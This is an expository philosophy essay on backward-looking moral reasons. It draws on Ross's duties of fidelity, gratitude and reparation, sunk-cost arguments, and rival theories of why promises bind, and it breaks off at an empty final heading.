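# Backward-looking moral reasons, and whether preferences over outcomes can capture them

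## What makes a moral reason backward-looking

A moral reason is a consideration that counts morally for or against doing something. Philosophers call a moral reason forward-looking when it concerns what an act would bring about. For example, giving a neighbour food would end their hunger, and a cruel remark would hurt whoever heard it. A backward-looking reason rests at least partly on something that has already happened. People turn up because they said they would, help an old friend move house because she once helped them, and pay for a window because they broke it.

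Utilitarians hold that the right act is whichever one produces the most good, so for them a past event matters only through its effects. The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross (1877–1971) argued in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, a chapter of his book *The Right and the Good* (1930), that this leaves out a large part of ordinary morality. Ross wrote that a plain man keeping a promise thinks "much more of the past than of the future".

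A *state* is how things are at one moment, described without saying how they came to be so. For example, a fence is down, its owner is away, and it is two o'clock. A *history* is the sequence of events and acts that led to a state. Different histories can end in the same state, since a fence may lie in the same position whether a storm or a careless driver knocked it over. Philosophers use *outcome* in two senses. In the narrow sense, an act's outcome is what the act causes. In the broad sense, it is everything that would be true if someone did the act, including the past. If you mend a fence after promising to, the narrow outcome is the mended fence and whatever follows from it. The broad outcome also includes the promise and the fact that you kept it.

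### One afternoon and four pasts

You have one free afternoon, and you can spend it helping Ana or helping Ben. Ana would gain 10 units of benefit from your help and Ben would gain 11. (The units are a simplification. Ross used them too, on the assumption that goodness comes in definite amounts, though he did not think anyone could measure them exactly.) Now consider four different pasts:

- Nothing relevant has happened between you and either of them.
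- You promised Ana this afternoon.
- Ana once gave up a day of her own to help you.
- You carelessly damaged something of Ana's.

Ana's present needs and Ben's are the same in all four pasts, and so is everything that would follow from helping either one.

You can test for a backward-looking reason by changing only the past, holding the present and all the available futures fixed, and seeing whether what you ought to do changes. If nothing relevant has happened, you should help Ben, who gains more. Ross agreed with the utilitarians that you ought to do what produces the most good when you have no special obligation. If you promised to help Ana, most people would say that you should help her instead. The favour and the damage are also reasons to help her, though perhaps weaker ones. No fact about the present or the future can explain the switch from Ben to Ana, because none of those facts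 has changed.

Holding things fixed takes some care, because the past usually affects or helps predict what happens next. Kauppinen (2020), in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, sets aside both kinds of connection. A mortgage taken out years ago matters to someone who wants to work less because the bank will pursue him for the payments. A string of failed diets matters because it predicts how the next one will go. Both connections are present in Ana's case. If you promised, she is probably expecting you and may have turned down other help. So we must also suppose that she would be equally disappointed whichever past was real, perhaps because she has forgotten the whole thing. Kauppinen similarly imagines a pill that erases the relevant memories.

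Cases this bare are strange, which is a fair reason for caution. Someone who feels bound to help a forgetful Ana may be carrying over a feeling from normal life, where people do remember and mind.

Your own memory is harder to hold fixed. If you remember promising in one past and not in the other, the two presents differ inside your head. We can avoid this by supposing that the version of you who made no promise falsely remembers making one. The two versions are then alike in every present respect, and both believe they owe Ana the afternoon, but only the one who promised does. Ross's account of rightness allows this, because he distinguished the act that is your duty from the act that it is reasonable, on your evidence, to think your duty. The test concerns what you ought to do given the facts, whether or not anyone could blame you for failing to do it.

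It also matters that 10 and 11 are close together. If Ben stood to gain 500, you should probably help him whatever you had said to Ana, and the test would show no change even though the promise still counted. Ross called a consideration of this kind a *prima facie duty*, one that always counts morally but that other considerations can outweigh. He apologised for the phrase because it wrongly suggests a duty that only seems to exist at first sight. Skelton (2024), in *Hierarchy and Heterarchy in Ross's Theories of the Right and the Good*, points out that on Ross's view an outweighed promise stays in force, so even someone who rightly breaks it must somehow make it up to the person let down. When the numbers are too far apart for the promise to change the verdict, this remaining duty is the better sign that a backward-looking reason was there.

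Teichmann (2013), in *The Importance of the Past*, discusses a definition by Anselm Müller on which a backward-looking reason need not concern the past. Müller's key idea is that some facts call for a response, whereas a good attracts someone to bring it about. A voter may respond to a party's prospects in the first way. Teichmann accepts that the cases are similar but limits the term to responses to past facts, partly because the voter, unlike the grateful person, also wants something in the future, which is for the party to come to power. The change-only-the-past test fits Teichmann's narrower usage.

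### What duties rest on

Ross sorted duties by the circumstances they rest on, and his first two categories cover the last three pasts in the example. The first contains duties that rest on a person's own previous acts. These are duties of fidelity, which come from a promise or something like one, and duties of reparation, which come from having done wrong. The second contains duties of gratitude, which rest on services others have done for that person.

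The rest of the list has less to do with history. Duties of justice rest on the fact or possibility that happiness is distributed out of line with merit. Duties of beneficence rest on the mere fact that there are others whose condition we could improve, and duties of self-improvement on the fact that we could improve our own. Ross added a duty not to injure others, which he thought more stringent than the duty to help them. He claimed no finality for the list and soon shortened it. As McNaughton (1996), in *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?*, recounts, Ross came to treat self-improvement and justice as parts of beneficence, which left five basic duties: fidelity, reparation, gratitude, beneficence and non-maleficence. (Merit is an awkward case, since people usually earn it by what they have already done, and it needs separate treatment.)

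McNaughton calls the headings boxes into which one can put duties, and observes that they do not determine which duties belong in them. The heading "previous acts of others" covers duties of gratitude for past services, but nothing in it rules out duties of revenge for past injuries. Nor does the fact that a duty belongs under a heading give anyone a reason to perform it. If we changed the past so that Ana had once insulted you, and you then chose Ben out of spite, your choice would also rest on the past. The test identifies what a person's supposed reason rests on, but showing that it is a good reason takes a further argument.

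### Equal goods, and 1,000 against 1,001

Ross gave two arguments that fidelity, at least, is a good reason in its own right. In the first, you can do equal good by keeping a promise or by helping someone to whom you promised nothing. If rightness depended only on producing the most good, the two acts would be equally right. But Ross said he would not hesitate to regard the promised act as his duty.

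This argument alone doesn't show much, because a utilitarian could concede that promises break ties and insist that the amount of good decides every other case. Ross's other argument answers that reply. In his example, keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for A, while another act would produce 1,001 for B, to whom you have promised nothing, and all the other consequences are equal in value. Ross denied that the one extra unit makes it your duty to help B. He thought only a much greater disparity would justify breaking the promise.

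He then varied the case. Suppose the 1,001 units would also go to A, through a different service from the one you promised. Ross still thought you should keep the promise. This variant shows that a promise does more than make A's good count for more than other people's. Both goods are A's, so extra weight on A's good cannot favour the promised act. The promise gives you a reason to perform one particular service. In another variant there is no promise, but A is a very good man and B a very bad one, and Ross again denied that one extra unit is enough to decide in B's favour.

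The gap in the Ana and Ben example is one unit in ten, while in Ross's example it is one in a thousand, so his verdict does not automatically apply here. Still, "Ben would have got a tenth more out of it" would be a poor justification to offer Ana.

Utilitarians have a reply, which Ross himself set out. Keeping a promise strengthens people's general trust in promises, and breaking one weakens it. If the gain in trust adds *x* units of good and the loss removes *y*, keeping the promise yields 1,000 + *x* and breaking it yields 1,001 − *y*, so keeping it produces more good whenever *x* + *y* is more than 1. In terms of the test, this amounts to claiming that one can never change whether a promise took place while holding the future fixed.

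Ross replied that, whatever the sizes of *x* and *y*, a rival act could have immediate benefits of 1,000 + *x* + *y* + *z*, where *z* is as small as you like. Even after the damage to trust, *y*, is subtracted, the rival act is still better by *z*. The utilitarian must then say that you should break the promise for the sake of *z*, which is the original difficulty again. Ross also imagined two men dying together alone, one of whom has made the other a promise that he could still fulfil. Keeping or breaking it cannot affect anybody's general trust, so *x* and *y* are both zero. Ross thought that anyone who believed the duty had therefore lapsed had not reflected on what a promise is.

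These arguments appeal to what people think on reflection. Ross admitted that he could offer no proof to a reader who did not find it self-evident that a promise has a claim on us, and could only invite that reader to reflect again. He regarded the convictions of thoughtful people as the data of ethics, much as sense-perceptions are the data of a science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) contrasts this with Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian of the previous generation, who thought moral philosophy should correct common moral thought as well as systematise it. A follower of Sidgwick can admit feeling the pull of the promise to the dying man and attribute it to a habit that serves people well in ordinary life. So Ross shows that maximizing good conflicts with a conviction most people hold firmly, but the algebra does not settle which of the two should give way.

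### Why an unchangeable past can still count

One objection to all backward-looking reasons is that choosing means affecting how things go, and nobody can affect what has already happened, so the past seems irrelevant to any choice.

The premises are true, but the conclusion does not follow, because the objection does not distinguish the fact a reason rests on, its ground, from the act the reason favours. Your promise to Ana is the ground, which is past, but the act of spending the afternoon with her is still in the future when you choose it. The act is in the future whether the reason is forward-looking or backward-looking, so someone who keeps a promise is not trying to change the past. Besides, if a ground had to be something you could change, present needs could not be grounds either. Ana needs help now, and nothing you do will make it false that she needed help at this moment. You can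 affect only what comes next, and both her need and your promise are relevant to that.

Teichmann's example is sending flowers to Emily because she drove you to hospital. He also describes a forward-looking motive that looks much the same from outside. You have noticed that people enjoy gifts more when they have done the giver a service, so you calculate that flowers will please Emily a good deal. In that case, the drive to hospital is evidence that she will probably enjoy them. If you learned that she doesn't care for flowers, you would lose that reason to send them. A grateful person who learned the same thing would look for another way to thank her.

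Those who think outcomes can capture backward-looking reasons can still count the past as part of an outcome, in the broad sense of the word. According to *Teleology, Consequentialism, and the Past*, classical utilitarianism gives the past no weight, but some other theories on which one should always choose the best outcome do. Teichmann (2018), in *Rational Choice Theory and Backward-Looking Motives*, denies that rational choice theory can describe people who act from gratitude or fidelity. Judging this disagreement requires a fuller account of the duties themselves.

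### Sunk costs

Economists have a sharper complaint about letting the past count. A sunk cost is a cost you can no longer recover, and to honour it is to give it weight in a present decision. Textbooks treat this as a fallacy. Bass's *Sunk Costs* takes an example from Robyn Dawes, in which two companions have paid a nonrefundable $100 deposit for a weekend at a resort. Halfway there, both feel slightly ill and would much rather be at home. If they drive on to avoid wasting the $100, they get the worse weekend and the money is still gone.

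Bass explains the economists' verdict with a comparison like the one in the change-only-the-past test. A second pair is on the same road, with the same preferences, prospects and remaining money, but they never paid a deposit and set out with $100 less. They should clearly turn back. The first pair faces the same present and the same futures, so they should turn back too.

Bass then replaces the deposit with a promise. You told a neighbour that you would take in his mail, but you have since fallen ill, and the trouble of doing it now exactly balances his mild annoyance if you don't. If you had promised nothing, it would make no difference which you did. By the reasoning that dismissed the deposit, it should make no difference now either, but few people will accept that. Bass concludes that standard decision theory is incomplete, but he recognizes that any adjustment that lets the promise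 count as a reason may also let the deposit count.

So a defender of backward-looking reasons has to say what separates the two. In a fifth version of the past, you have already spent three afternoons working on Ana's shed, unasked, and a fourth would still bring her a benefit of 10. Most people would say you should help Ben. If they are right, this past makes no difference to what you should do, although it took more effort from you than making the promise did.

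The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Sunk Costs, Rationality, and Acting for the Sake of the Past* (2004), questioned whether sunk costs deserve their bad name. *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces his central idea. Other people may have made great sacrifices for a valuable project that they can no longer complete. If you finish it, their efforts will not have been wasted, and Kelly says that you *redeem* them. One can reasonably want to do that. *The sunk cost fallacy is actually not always a fallacy* (2020) explains why this goes beyond using the past to make predictions. Even someone who could foresee every consequence of every option would need to know the past to know which option redeems anything.

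Kelly argues that if honouring sunk costs means being readier to continue something because one has already invested in it, then it is not always irrational, since redeeming other people's sacrifices is an instance of it. His opponents can narrow the definition to exclude anyone who independently prefers to finish what has been started. But the definition then also excludes standard examples, such as the argument that the United States had to stay in Vietnam because of the lives already lost. Kelly need not endorse that argument. A person who would sacrifice many more lives to redeem the dead may be valuing redemption far too highly, but that does not show that it is a mistake to take the past into account at all.

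Kelly doesn't give a way to tell which past efforts deserve this respect. Brian Weatherson raised the problem in *Sunk Costs* (2004) with the example of a baseball player whom the Boston Red Sox kept on the field long after it was clear that he would not justify his $5 million salary. Nobody thinks the team had a reason to redeem that contract. Kelly's remark that "no particular preference can be intrinsically irrational", quoted in the 2020 commentary, doesn't help because it would excuse everyone, including the Red Sox and the couple on the road to the resort.

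According to Kauppinen, a past investment is a sunk cost if and only if nothing you can do, now or later, will make a noteworthy difference to its value for you. Suppose you paid $120 to see one band, and someone then gives you a free ticket to a band you like better, playing the same night. Using the first ticket will not make it a better purchase, so the $120 is sunk. But if a lawyer who once nearly lost his life to addiction takes a job helping young addicts, he gives those bad years a point they would otherwise lack, so they are not a sunk cost. He cannot change what happened, but later events settle some truths about earlier ones. Kauppinen borrows Arthur Danto's example that no chronicler in 1618, however well informed, could have known he was recording the start of the Thirty Years War.

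This works well for the cases Kauppinen has in mind, which concern a person's own good rather than morality. It does not explain the promise to Ana, because your reason to help her has nothing to do with getting a better return on having promised. The difference seems to be that the promise involves another person. The couple can write off their $100, and you can write off your three afternoons on the shed, because those losses are nobody else's, but you cannot write off your promise to Ana or the damage you did to something of hers. This is an example of the "highly personal character of duty" that Ross complained utilitarianism neglects. Kelly's examples fit this contrast less well. The people whose work you might redeem may be dead and may never have had any dealings with you, so it is hard to say that you would wrong them by leaving it unfinished.

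## How a promise creates a reason

Ana can cancel your promise to her, but you cannot, because she is the *promisee*, the person to whom the promise was made, and you are the *promisor*. Promises also differ from other duties in how they arise. You owe it to everyone not to injure them, whether or not you agreed to, but you owe Ana this afternoon only because you chose to promise it to her. You would also owe her something if you carelessly broke her window, but a promise is an act whose purpose is to make you owe something.

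The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) describes promises as a special puzzle for moral theories because people seem able to create duties by saying certain words. In his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume called this "one of the most mysterious and incomprehensible operations that can possibly be imagined" and compared it to transubstantiation, the Catholic doctrine that a priest's words turn bread and wine into the body and blood of Christ.

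### Offer and acceptance

A promise begins with an offer. You tell Ana that you will give her the afternoon, and you intend her to understand that you are committing yourself rather than predicting how you will spend the day. Philosophers usually add that you must do this voluntarily and knowingly, so that a promise extracted by threats or fraud does not bind you.

Ana must then accept, or at least not refuse. Philosophers call this *uptake*. Stephen Darwall compares a promise to a gift, which you cannot give to someone who won't take it. If Ana had told you not to bother, the same words would have been only an attempt to promise, and you would owe her nothing today. So the duty depends on two past acts, your offer and her acceptance.

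Nick Leonard points to small children and people with severe cognitive limitations, who cannot accept a promise in the normal way but to whom we still seem to owe fidelity. One suggestion is that a parent can accept a promise for a child, as a parent might accept money for one. Hallie Liberto argues that acceptance can even come after the obligation already exists, for example when the promisee is absent at the time of the promise. Acceptance would still matter on this view.

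### A duty to one person

A *directed duty* is a duty you owe to a particular person, whom you wrong if you break it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described the promisee as gaining "a temporary authority or sovereignty" over one matter that was previously the promisor's to decide. If you fail to turn up, the neighbours may think badly of you, but Ana has a complaint that they lack. Woods, in *The Normative Force of Promising*, adds that if she lets you off, other people usually lose their standing to hold it against you.

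Who the promisee is depends on whom you promised in the past, not on who would benefit. If a dying man gets you to promise that his niece will have his house, she gains the house, but he is the promisee.

The order of past events can matter as well. In *The Point of Promises*, Riedener and Schwind imagine that Ottoline promises her bicycle first to Bertrand and later to Ludwig, and has equally good reasons to give it to either. She should give it to Bertrand, but if she had promised it to Ludwig first, she should give it to him. The second promise still matters, since she may have to offer Ludwig her unicycle instead. The earlier promise does not always take priority, however. Someone who has agreed to have coffee with a friend may validly accept a once-in-a-lifetime invitation to tea with the Queen.

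*Release* is the promisee's act of cancelling the promise. If Ana tells you not to worry about this afternoon, your duty ends, and only she could have ended it that way. Whether you have a duty therefore depends on the whole sequence of promises and releases, not only on whether you once promised. If you promise again after she releases you, you owe her the afternoon after all.

Thomas Hobbes thought that a promise to oneself never binds, because someone who is both promisor and promisee can release himself at any moment. Some recent philosophers reply that certain commitments to oneself, such as vows, cannot be revoked. Others accept that you can release yourself but deny that this makes the promise empty.

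### When the point is gone

A duty can also end without anyone cancelling it. In one of Riedener and Schwind's examples, Karen collects wooden ship models, and Leo, delighted that someone shares his passion, promises her his model of HMS *Beagle*. She then loses all interest, sells her collection and demands the *Beagle* to use as kindling. She has not released Leo from his promise, but he doesn't have to give her the model.

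Riedener and Schwind explain this with what they call the *point* of a promise. When you promise to do something, you communicate, openly or by implication, a reason to do it for the other person's sake. That reason exists independently of the promise, which strengthens it and protects it against some of the considerations that would normally compete with it, such as a slightly more attractive invitation. The duty to keep the promise disappears if the reason does.

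Whether a promise lapses depends on the reason the promisor communicated, even if a different one privately moved her. Suppose Alice tells Brandon that she will meet him at the pub at eight, and both understand that they will have a drink together, but she secretly wants to meet the bartender. She must still go if the bartender is off sick, but she doesn't have to if a curfew begins at one minute past eight, because then they can't have the drink. The lapse depends on both a present fact, the curfew, and a past one, what she and Brandon understood the meeting to be for.

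This also explains why the duty may not match the literal words of the promise. Alice wrongs Brandon if she arrives at eight and leaves a minute later, even though she did what she said she would. If Eve promises to wear a red jacket so that Joel can spot her in a crowd, she can wear an equally bright yellow one, as long as she warns him.

A promisor cannot always decide alone that a promise has lost its point. Rose, a devout Christian, promises Sam that she will help baptise his daughter, for the good of the child's soul, but then loses her faith. Riedener and Schwind think she still owes Sam her help if he could reasonably keep his faith even after learning the arguments that persuaded her.

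Let *r* be the strength of your reason to do something for Ana's sake before you promise it. On Riedener and Schwind's view, promising multiplies this strength by some *k* greater than 1, giving *k* × *r*, rather than adding a fixed amount *c*, giving *r* + *c*. They point out that if you promise to pass on someone's regards, you have only a feeble obligation to do it, so a fixed *c* would have to be tiny. But if you promise an imprisoned friend that you will look after her daughter, you may greatly change what you owe. Multiplication fits both cases because the change it makes is proportional to *r*. Someone who prefers addition could answer that *c* need not be fixed. Michael Gill, for instance, has argued that a promise is stronger the more the promisee values having it kept.

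When *r* is zero, multiplying it still gives zero. Suppose Yuri promises Zora to count the blades of grass in his garden, and both know that there is no reason to do so. On the multiplying view, he owes her nothing. David Owens thinks that people can owe each other such things. He uses the term *bare wronging* for a breach that wrongs the promisee even though there was no independent reason to do the promised act. Riedener and Schwind reply that the supposed examples from everyday life all turn out to have a point. A silly request gives you some reason to grant it, and two people who promise each other to exercise may each want someone they would be embarrassed to skip it in front of. If they are right, promising turns a reason you already had into a duty and never creates a reason from nothing.

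Riedener and Schwind may also disagree with Ross about one of his cases. Ross thought you should perform the service you promised to A even if a different service would give A one more unit of good. They would agree when the two services are hard to compare. For example, Alice can't send Brandon a box of records instead of meeting him, even if the records would cheer him up as much, because he could reasonably prefer either. But they would let her substitute something that would definitely serve the point of the promise at least as well.

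### Performance, breach and afterwards

Once you have spent the afternoon with Ana as agreed, your promise requires nothing more of you. Sometimes another person does what you promised to do. If Norah promises to return Oscar's book by Saturday, and a friend takes it from her room on Friday and gives it to him, Norah no longer has to do anything. If the friend instead takes it on a trip and brings it back to Norah on Sunday, she has missed the deadline through no fault of her own, but she must still give Oscar the book that day.

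After breaking a promise, a person may owe only an apology and some compensation. Riedener and Schwind give the example of Melody, who promised Lynn that she would be faithful and ruined their relationship with a long affair. She owes Lynn an apology, and perhaps reparation, but not celibacy after they separate. Nathan, who promised his children that he would quit smoking and then smoked at a party, has to apologise and also not smoke again. His promise was for the sake of his health, which he can still protect, whereas Melody can no longer have the trusting relationship that hers was for. The legal philosopher John Gardner held more generally that a duty arising from a breach exists to serve the reasons for the original duty as far as is still possible.

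So if you miss Ana's afternoon, what you owe her depends on what it was for. If you were going to mend her roof, you should probably go tomorrow. If it was her birthday party, going tomorrow is no substitute. Either way, your duty now comes from breaking the promise as well as from making it. If she had released you the day before, you could have stayed at home just as you did without owing her an apology.

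### Promising as a social practice

All this describes how promises work without explaining why anyone has to keep them. Philosophers have tried to explain this by appeal to a social practice, the expectations promises raise, and a power to bind oneself. Woods tests theories of promising on two cases in which the usual benefits are missing.

In the *plant promise*, you tell a dying friend that you will water her plant after her death. The plant is ugly, watering it twice a week is a nuisance, and nobody else knows what you said. You let it die and feel no guilt. In the *loan promise*, an unreliable friend borrows a small sum and promises to repay it within a week. The lender has plenty of money and feels sorry for him, but doesn't expect to get it back, and the friend never repays it. Woods thinks both promisers had a reason to do as they promised, even if it was a small one.

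Hume thought that promising depends on a human convention, and that people who had never lived in society could not make promises even if they could read one another's minds. Liberman (2020), in *Consequentialism and Promises*, summarises Hume's account of why the convention is useful. You need help with your harvest this week, and your neighbour will need it next week. If neither of you can rely on the other to return the favour, neither will help first, and you both lose. People therefore adopt a form of words on the understanding that nobody will trust them again if they use it and then don't do what they said. At first they keep their promises out of self-interest, and moral approval comes later, as they see that everyone gains.

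The damage that breaking a promise does to the convention can't explain why you should keep it in either of Woods's cases. Nobody will learn about the plant, and nobody will be surprised when an unreliable borrower again fails to repay. Woods admits that the explanation from damage is only a cartoon of Hume's view. On a more faithful reading, the moral force comes from feelings that people acquire by living under the convention, and someone with those feelings would disapprove of letting the plant die even if nobody found out. This won't satisfy a critic who thinks you would owe it to your friend to keep the plant alive whatever you or anyone else felt about it.

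In *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), the American philosopher John Rawls developed a different version while defending utilitarianism against Ross. He distinguished between justifying a practice and justifying a particular action within it. People who run a sport can debate whether new rules would make a better game, but a player mid-match cannot claim an extra turn on the ground that it would be best on the whole. Rawls thought promising was similar. People have the practice so that they can rely on one another and plan ahead, which they can do only if promisors give up the right to recalculate what would be best. If a promisor's only explanation for breaking his word were that it was best on the whole, we would doubt that he understood what "I promise" means.

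Rawls thought that promisors can still ask whether a recognised excuse applies, such as that keeping the promise would have extremely severe consequences, or that the circumstances everyone took for granted have changed. If no excuse applies, in Rawls's words, "The promisor is bound because he promised". That is a backward-looking reason, although the case for having the practice of promising is forward-looking.

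Rawls discussed a son's secret promise to his dying father about the family estate. He agreed with Ross that secrecy protects the son from censure but does not weaken his obligation. On the practice view, the plant promise binds you too, because secrecy is not one of the excuses for breaking a promise. A bad reputation is not an excuse either, so the borrower should repay.

It is less clear why you should follow the rules when breaking them would hurt neither the practice nor any living person. Rawls answered in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) with a principle of fairness, which requires anyone who voluntarily takes the benefits of a just practice to do their part in it. On this view, someone who makes a promise and then breaks it is free riding. But that seems to make breaking a promise unfair to everyone who keeps the practice going. T. M. Scanlon objected that practice views of this kind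 misidentify the victim, because the person you primarily wrong is the promisee.

Woods's own view still relies on the practice of promising but tries to avoid the problem. The rules of promising make a person who breaks a promise liable to blame, and they also determine who may do the blaming, usually the promisee. Most of us want not to be blameworthy, especially to people we care about, and according to Woods this desire gives us the reason to keep our promises. The reason applies in the plant and loan cases because you can be liable to blame that nobody will ever express. The drawback is that the reason depends on having the desire. Woods thinks nearly everyone has some general desire of this sort, but concedes that establishing this would take further work.

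### Expectations

Scanlon's alternative makes the promisee central from the start. Suppose you deliberately lead Ana to expect that you will come. You know she wants assurance, you act to give it to her, and you have good reason to think you have succeeded. Both of you know all this about each other. Scanlon's Principle F then requires you to come, unless she consents to your staying away or you have a special justification. He defends the principle by arguing that people's reasons for not wanting to be deceived outweigh other people's reasons for deceiving them.

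The theory neatly explains directed duty and release. Ana is the one you wrong because you gave the assurance to her, and she can release you because the principle no longer applies once she consents to your not coming. Scanlon also thought the theory didn't need a social practice of promising, since you can give someone this kind of assurance without one.

Woods counts the plant promise against Scanlon because your friend is dead and nobody is harmed when you break it. This seems hasty, because all the conditions in Principle F concern what happened when you gave the assurance. Your friend wanted the assurance, believed you and died still expecting you to keep your promise, so the principle as worded covers her. Scanlon's difficulty is in justifying the principle, because it is hard to say what reason a person who no longer exists has against being let down.

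Scanlon has more trouble with the loan promise. The borrower knows that the lender has low expectations of him, so he has no good reason to believe he has given any assurance, and Principle F does not apply. Scanlon accepted this for a similar case and argued that the borrower should repay out of gratitude. Woods replies that failing to repay might be ungrateful, but it also wrongs the lender by breaking a promise. We can test the gratitude explanation by changing only the past, so that the loan, the kindness behind it and the low expectations are the same, but the borrower said frankly that he might never repay. If he has less reason to repay in that version, gratitude cannot be the whole explanation.

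Principle F therefore handles lost expectations better than expectations that never formed. The forgetful Ana in the earlier example once had the assurance, so you still have a duty to her. On Judith Jarvis Thomson's version, a promise is an invitation to rely on the promisor, and breaking it wrongs only someone who loses by relying, so neither the dead friend nor the sceptical lender has any complaint.

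### A power to bind oneself

Hart, Joseph Raz and others hold that people simply have the power that Hume found mysterious. Philosophers call this kind of power a *normative power*, the ability to change what people owe one another by an act intended to change it. Ana uses a similar power when she lets you borrow her car, since her consent permits you to take something you previously had to leave alone.

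To avoid Hume's comparison with magic, defenders of the power explain it through the value of having it. Raz thinks that promises, like decisions, help people shape their own lives, and that people can also cooperate and form relationships that require trust by committing themselves to others. Owens thinks that people want authority over some of what others do, and want it for its own sake. If you promise Ana a lift home, she gains the right to require it of you, and she may value that right apart from any wish to know how she will get home. Seana Shiffrin argues that people need the power in order to have close relationships on terms of equal respect.

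Raz also held that a promise gives you two reasons, one to do the promised act and another, which he called an *exclusionary reason*, not to act on various considerations against it. If you have promised Ana the afternoon, you are supposed to leave the pleasure of staying in bed out of your decision, not weigh it against her claim. Riedener and Schwind borrow this idea to describe how a promise protects its point. The idea explains how a promisor can go wrong merely by reopening the question, which Ross's comparison of 1,000 with 1,001 does not explain.

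On this view you owe it to your dead friend to do the watering because you promised to, she accepted and she never released you. Philosophers disagree about whether Owens can say this. Woods thinks Owens's theory can account for the plant promise, but James Stacey Taylor argues that someone who is dead or absent cannot exercise authority over anybody. Woods objects instead that the lender in the loan promise will never invoke the right to repayment, and so has no obvious interest in having it. But if people want such authority for its own sake, as Owens claims, a lender who expects nothing might still want to decide whether to forgive the debt.

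A more general worry is that a power may be worth having even though we don't have it. It would be useful if a family could end a feud by declaring it over, but the declaration would not remove the bitterness. A defender can reply that a feud consists of feelings and actions, which don't change on command, whereas a duty consists of what one person may demand of another. The usefulness of letting people change those demands is at least relevant to whether they can. How far the reply succeeds depends on whether one thinks moral claims in general rest on people's interests.

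### Keeping promises for their results

In all these theories except the caricature of Hume, your reason to keep a promise depends on something you did in the past, whether you used the words that the practice provides, gave an assurance, or exercised a power. Act consequentialists, for whom the right act is the one with the best consequences, try to explain the reason using only the present and the future. On their usual account, a promise matters because it leaves the promisee with an expectation, and meeting expectations tends to make people better off. Jan Narveson notes that the benefit starts before the promised act, since the promisee can look forward to it and plan around it.

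P. S. Atiyah, who did not hold this view, showed how much it can explain. On this view, a promise binds only if it is communicated and accepted, because otherwise there is no useful expectation. It binds more strongly when the expectation is firmer, and it gives way when keeping it would be disastrous. Promises obtained by fraud or coercion don't bind because a practice that enforced them would be less useful.

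On this theory, though, you should let the plant die if you can find anything slightly better to do. Some act consequentialists accept such results. Narveson claims that most people would not bother to keep a promise once it was clear that the promisee had stopped caring. Others doubt the judgements the objection relies on. Alastair Norcross imagines John, who promised his dying grandfather to return a stolen statue to a long-abandoned temple. On the way, a merchant offers him a moderate sum for it, and selling would do the most good. Norcross grants that we are inclined to think John should keep his promise, but he thinks we may be responding to John's character. Someone properly committed to his word would find it hard to break a promise even when he should, and such a person might do more good over a lifetime.

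Norcross adds that it is hard to describe in detail a case where breaking the promise clearly has better results and would also clearly be wrong. Liberman offers a case in which Alyssa and Brendan are strangers on a plane that has sat on the tarmac for hours. Brendan asks Alyssa to promise to post a one-star review of the airline, and she does. He will never check, nobody overheard, she breaks casual promises so often that one more won't affect her habits, and another bad review won't affect the airline. Writing it would take a few minutes and remind her of a miserable day. Liberman thinks Alyssa has at least a weak obligation to write it, but grants that other people's reactions may be murkier and that committed act consequentialists will disagree. Since their own theory rests partly on intuitions that their opponents reject, Liberman doesn't think examples can settle the dispute.

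Another objection, which Liberman sets out, is that the expectation account is circular. On this account, you have a good reason to keep a promise to Ana only if she expects you to keep it. She will expect that only if she believes the promise obliges you, since the obligation is what makes you likely to keep it. But the promise obliges you only if she has that expectation, so neither the obligation nor the expectation can come first.

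Liberman thinks act consequentialists can avoid this problem by appealing to a convention. If a general habit of keeping promises makes everybody better off, they can justify the habit on that ground, and Ana can base her expectation on it. This solution is harder for Scanlon to adopt, because he wanted to explain promises without a practice. Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace raised this objection to his view and proposed a hybrid, in which the practice gives the promisee grounds for trust and the betrayal of that trust explains why the promisee is the one wronged. Abraham Roth has suggested a different solution. When you form an intention to take a walk, you believe, without needing evidence, that you will take it. A promisee may accept a promise in a similar way, by intending that the promisor will perform.

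The convention breaks the circle by explaining why Ana expects you to come. But it doesn't show that you should come when you could do more good elsewhere, so the original problem returns. An act consequentialist has to decide each time whether to keep the promise, and promisors who decide case by case will often decide in their own favour.

Michael Cholbi argues that the theory also requires too much. In his example, Matilda and Ned are perfect for each other but wary of commitment after their earlier relationships. They would both be much happier if they married, so if promises matter because of the good that assurance does, they seem morally obliged to make their vows. But most people think we are usually free not to make promises. Liberman replies that Ned may want Matilda to marry him because she chooses to, in which case a vow made out of duty would not do the good that was supposed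 to require it. She accepts that promising will still be obligatory in some cases.

### Rules that people could live by

Brad Hooker defends a form of *rule consequentialism*, which applies the test of consequences to moral rules instead of single acts. To find out whether an act is wrong, we ask which moral code could be expected to do the most good if almost everybody in each generation grew up accepting it, and then whether that code prohibits the act. Hooker counts well-being as the good, with extra weight for the people who are worst off. Rawls's 1955 argument concerned practices that people take part in, whereas Hooker asks which code it would be best for people to have.

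Hooker wants his theory to agree with Ross and the power theorists about promises, including that the duty to keep one depends on past events and does not lapse just because nobody would benefit. He argues that the best code would not let people break promises whenever keeping them did no good. Keeping a promise is often a nuisance, so promisors would persuade themselves that keeping theirs had no benefit, and promisees would lose the security that makes promises useful. If Hooker is right, the plant promise binds you because people do better under a rule without that exception, even though the exception would do no harm in this case.

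An old objection to rule consequentialism is that it collapses into act consequentialism. If a rule has bad results in some situation, adding an exception would improve it, and after enough exceptions the two theories would recommend the same acts. Hooker replies that people have to learn the rules, and each exception makes the code harder to teach and absorb. Eventually, adding another exception would do more harm than good.

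Woods thinks the exceptions needed here would cause little trouble, because we already handle promises with many fine-grained exceptions, and a secret promise to someone who has since died is easy to recognise and harmless to break. Liberman's objection starts from excuses that most people accept, such as that the promise rested on a false belief or conflicts with a more important obligation. A promisor eager to escape could exploit these as readily as the excuse that nobody would benefit. If the danger of self-serving judgement justifies Hooker in rejecting that last excuse, it seems to justify rejecting the widely accepted ones too. She suggests that he might rely on other people to blame promisors who misjudge, but a more permissive rule might then turn out best, and he would lose the strict duty he was defending.

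### What moves people to keep their word

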